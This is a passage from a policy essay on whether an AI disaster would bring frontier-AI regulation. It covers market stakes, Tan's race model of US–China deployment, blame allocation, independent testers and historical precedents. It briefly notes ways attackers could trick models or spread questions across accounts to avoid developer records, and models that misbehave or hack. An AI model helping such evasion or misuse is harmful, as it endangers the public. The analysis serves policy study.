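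Share prices and debt may matter more to politicians. In *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500*, Scott (2026) puts AI-related companies at nearly half the value of the S&P 500, though the figure depends on which companies count as AI-related. By October 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt that year for advanced computing, five times as much as in all of 2023, according to a Federal Reserve report summarised in 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*. The report also warned that an unexpected fall in profits could push down markets, tighten credit and reduce investment.

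Trump has already used the boom as an argument against regulation. In November 2025 he called the American economy the "hottest" in the world because of AI investment and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow it, according to Mugglehead. The strength of this argument depends on the rule. Safety tests and incident reports would cost little compared with the $646 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2026, but a long pause could make much of that investment worthless.

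Politicians may oppose a rule before they know how much it would cost. After Deepwater Horizon, forecasts of lost jobs turned Louisiana's leaders against a drilling moratorium that did much less damage than they feared. An AI disaster could also make investors sell shares before Congress did anything, and companies could then blame the fall in prices on the threat of regulation. But a falling market could also help regulation pass. In July 2002 it helped to pass the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, because investors had stopped trusting companies' accounts.

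### China and the logic of a race

The fear of falling behind China is about security as well as money. In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) describe the United States and China as competing for a form of AI that would give the winner an advantage its rival could not match. They think China cannot currently accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models, and that the United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty.

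Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this fear into a mathematical model. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*, of which the loser of the race gets a share *S*. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

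Winner: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Loser: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player deploys first if winning is worth more than losing. Both payoffs contain the same term for the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels when the player compares them. The player therefore deploys whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

and *D* appears nowhere in this condition.

Suppose the AI is worth 60 if it is safe, costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. If a catastrophe would do 100 in damage to each player, winning is worth −30 and losing −50. If it would do 1,000, winning is worth −480 and losing −500. Winning is better by 20 in both cases, so each player races to deploy an AI it expects to do more harm than good. Both would be better off if nobody deployed it.

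The result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one player holds back, the rival deploys anyway, at the same time and with the same chance of catastrophe. If holding back might mean that nobody deploys, or that the rival spends longer on safety, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and its size matters again. Tan contrasts the model with an earlier one from RAND, a research organisation, in which the players choose before the race starts and can cooperate if the danger is large enough compared with the prize.

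The model also depends on both players suffering equally from a catastrophe and expecting almost nothing from second place. If the loser received half the prize, neither player would gain by going first. If each player believes its own AI is safer than its rival's, greater danger makes both hurry, because each wants to keep the other from deploying first.

On these assumptions, a warning shot that made both players more afraid would either change nothing or speed up the race. Tan makes an exception for a disaster bad enough to make governments change the payoffs, for instance by requiring developers to put down a deposit that they lose if they deploy an uncertified system. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, a penalty of just over 40, paid only by the winner and only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, would make losing the race better than winning it.

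A government can impose such a penalty on its own companies without a treaty. The model is therefore a good argument against relying on developers' fear of disaster, but a weaker one against relying on domestic law. It still helps explain why a law might fail to pass, since a senator who believes that China will deploy anyway has reason to think the penalty would help China.

### Who would get the blame

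Several parties could share responsibility for an AI disaster, and each explanation would point to a different remedy.

| Party blamed | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted attack on a power grid | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A terrorist tricked a model into helping | A criminal gang used a model to break in | Prosecution and checks on users |
| Firm that deployed or supplied technology | A supplier made dangerous DNA without checking the order | The utility left its network poorly protected | Rules for DNA suppliers or utilities |
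| Developer | The model gave dangerous help | The model could hack and lacked good safeguards | Tests before release, or liability |
| Foreign state | A weapons programme made the virus | Military hackers planned the attack | Sanctions, retaliation and more spending on defence |

Only blaming the developer leads directly to rules for frontier models.

A pandemic would be especially hard to trace. Investigators would have to show that somebody had made the virus and that AI had given important help. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. A developer's records might contain the decisive conversation, but only if the company had kept it, and the company would have a reason not to publicise it. A careful attacker could also spread questions across several accounts, or run a freely available model on a private computer, which would leave the developer with no records.

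Investigators could probably identify an attack on infrastructure more easily, but the developer might still escape most of the blame. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers within a day and disrupted British hospitals. People could blame the hackers, whom investigators later linked to North Korea, or hospitals that had not installed an available fix, or Microsoft, whose software contained the flaw. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Britain responded by centralising how it handles such attacks. In 2021, after hackers caused fuel shortages by attacking the Colonial Pipeline, the US government ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Both governments concentrated on defending likely victims and did not make software companies liable for dangerous flaws.

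A developer would find it hardest to shift blame if its own model had killed people without anyone misusing it. OpenAI, for example, attributed the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. But when harm builds up slowly, establishing the basic facts can take years. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a panel where Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute recalled that governments needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies before they had enough evidence to act on social media. He expected private conversations with chatbots to be even harder to study.

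### Who else can test a frontier model

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA could not certify aircraft without Boeing's engineers. Governments are in a somewhat better position with AI, because capable testers work outside the companies. The UK institute tests how well new models can hack, but its simulated networks may lack some defences that real ones have. In the United States, the National Security Agency runs classified hacking tests, and non-profits such as METR also evaluate models.

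Most of these testers depend on the companies' permission. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators mostly rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access, and generally cannot force companies to disclose their training data or safety results. They also compare the £100 million over two years that Britain promised its institute in 2023 with the $527 billion that industry was expected to invest in 2026. That comparison overstates the problem, since testers do not have to build data centres or train frontier models, but they do have to compete with AI companies for experienced staff.

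Congress could quickly require access by law. Building a staff would take much longer, and a disaster could temporarily make hiring harder if every government began recruiting the same few hundred people.

Investigators might also be unable to find out what went wrong. *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, contrasts AI with aviation. After a plane crash, engineers can usually trace the failure to particular parts or decisions. When a model misbehaves, its developers mostly retrain it until it does so less often, without learning exactly why it misbehaved.

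This makes a detailed technical rulebook hard to write, but it doesn't prevent regulation. Congress could put the burden of proof on AI developers, as it did on drug companies in 1962. Deciding what counts as good evidence would be difficult, because it is much easier to show through testing that a model can do something dangerous than that it never will.

### Arguments about warning shots

Many people who work on AI policy expect a warning shot to make strong rules possible. For that to happen, the event would have to occur while governments could still control the technology. It would also have to be sudden, frightening and worse than people expected, since a series of slowly worsening cyberattacks could get people used to them. People would have to see AI as the cause and respond by wanting to restrict it, and somebody would need to have a proposal ready.

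Few likely disasters meet all these conditions. A pandemic would be frightening enough, but people might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. An attack that caused a long blackout would affect everyone in the area, but experts have warned of such attacks for years. Pictures of armed robots used against protesters would be shocking, but people might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer instead of the companies that develop frontier models.

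Wilkinson and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that governments will probably not cooperate on AI until inaction becomes too harmful, and that a crisis could then weaken vetoes and force quick decisions. Their best example is the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter international capital rules for banks. The crisis hurt all the major economies at once, its causes were fairly well understood, and central banks already had the authority to act. Their main example of failure is COVID-19, which has caused more than seven million officially recorded deaths. Countries disputed its origin, and the World Health Organization could not make governments comply.

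Three cases cannot establish which conditions matter, but The Option Space, a newsletter, reaches similar conclusions from a partly different set. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 sent radiation across Europe, and countries agreed on two treaties within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them. The Three Mile Island accident harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty.

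Three Mile Island is also the best precedent for an older, more optimistic forecast that a disaster clearly caused by an AI company would bring severe restrictions. The accident released little radiation and killed nobody immediately, yet regulators demanded costly changes and companies cancelled many planned reactors. On this view, COVID-19 led to little reform because people saw it as a natural disaster, whereas after an AI disaster voters would be angry with the company that caused it.

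The forecast is plausible, but the nuclear accident is an imperfect precedent for AI. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also already licensed every commercial reactor, so it could tighten its requirements without a new law. No federal agency licenses frontier models, so Congress would first have to give regulators that power.

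Another reply is that guns and oil spills are poor comparisons because politicians could feel personally safe from them. Advanced AI could kill everyone, including presidents and senators, so leaders who understood this would treat it like the threat of war. They might do so before any disaster, just as governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons early.

Leaders' self-interest could matter a lot, but earlier cases suggest it would not be enough. Steve Scalise, now the House majority leader, continued to oppose gun control after a gunman badly wounded him in 2017. The British prime minister and the American president both went to hospital with COVID-19. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, then built tens of thousands because neither trusted the other. AI could be different if leaders believed it threatened them no matter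 who built it. A disaster caused by a terrorist or a foreign army would do little to convince them of that.

### Responses that speed AI up

An AI disaster could persuade governments to build more powerful AI faster. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could respond that the country urgently needs better AI to design vaccines, or that a smarter model would have recognised that the terrorist was tricking it. After a cyberattack they could argue, with some justification, that defenders need the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

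Like the case for arming teachers after a school shooting, the argument is for using more of the dangerous technology as protection. It is probably stronger for AI, because a good model can repair thousands of computer systems before anyone attacks them, whereas an armed teacher can usually act only once a shooting has begun. Governments can also fund defence and regulate at the same time, as Florida did after Parkland. But funding for defence is much easier to pass than regulation, because companies gain from it and nobody has to agree on whom to blame. Politicians could then point to the spending as their response and postpone the rules.

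Governments also sometimes use a disaster to justify an unrelated plan. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government and used the September 11 attacks to argue for an invasion. Opponents of superintelligence could use a small AI disaster in the same way, but so could people who want a larger military AI programme, and the better-prepared side would have an advantage.

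### What more deaths would change

A higher death toll would most weaken the obstacles that depend on public indifference. House leaders can keep a bill off the floor when few people are watching, but that would be much harder if thousands of bereaved families were asking for a vote. A president would find it harder to call the danger a hoax. Companies might stop openly opposing rules, as the accountants did after WorldCom. Even state gun laws may fit this pattern, since the deadliest shootings seem to have led states controlled by either party to tighten them.

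AI's economic importance would become a weaker obstacle to regulation only if a disaster did damage that was large compared with the industry's value to the country. Pensions would still depend just as much on AI shares after a disaster that killed a few hundred people. But if a disaster shut down the economy for months, the economic losses from strict rules could seem small by comparison.

Disputes over blame depend more on the kind of disaster than on its size. Fifty deaths caused by a company's own model could produce a clearer case for regulation than a million deaths from a virus of uncertain origin. A very large disaster might even make the cause harder to establish, because governments would be busy treating the sick or restoring power while records disappeared.

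A deadlier disaster could make rivalry with China a bigger obstacle, especially if Americans held China responsible. Cooperation would clearly become easier only if the disaster hurt both countries and neither could blame the other.

A deadlier disaster would also bring money for independent testing, but training experienced testers would still take years. In the meantime, officials would need the developers' help to write detailed rules, and the companies would keep sending lawyers to meetings about the rules long after most of the public had stopped paying attention.
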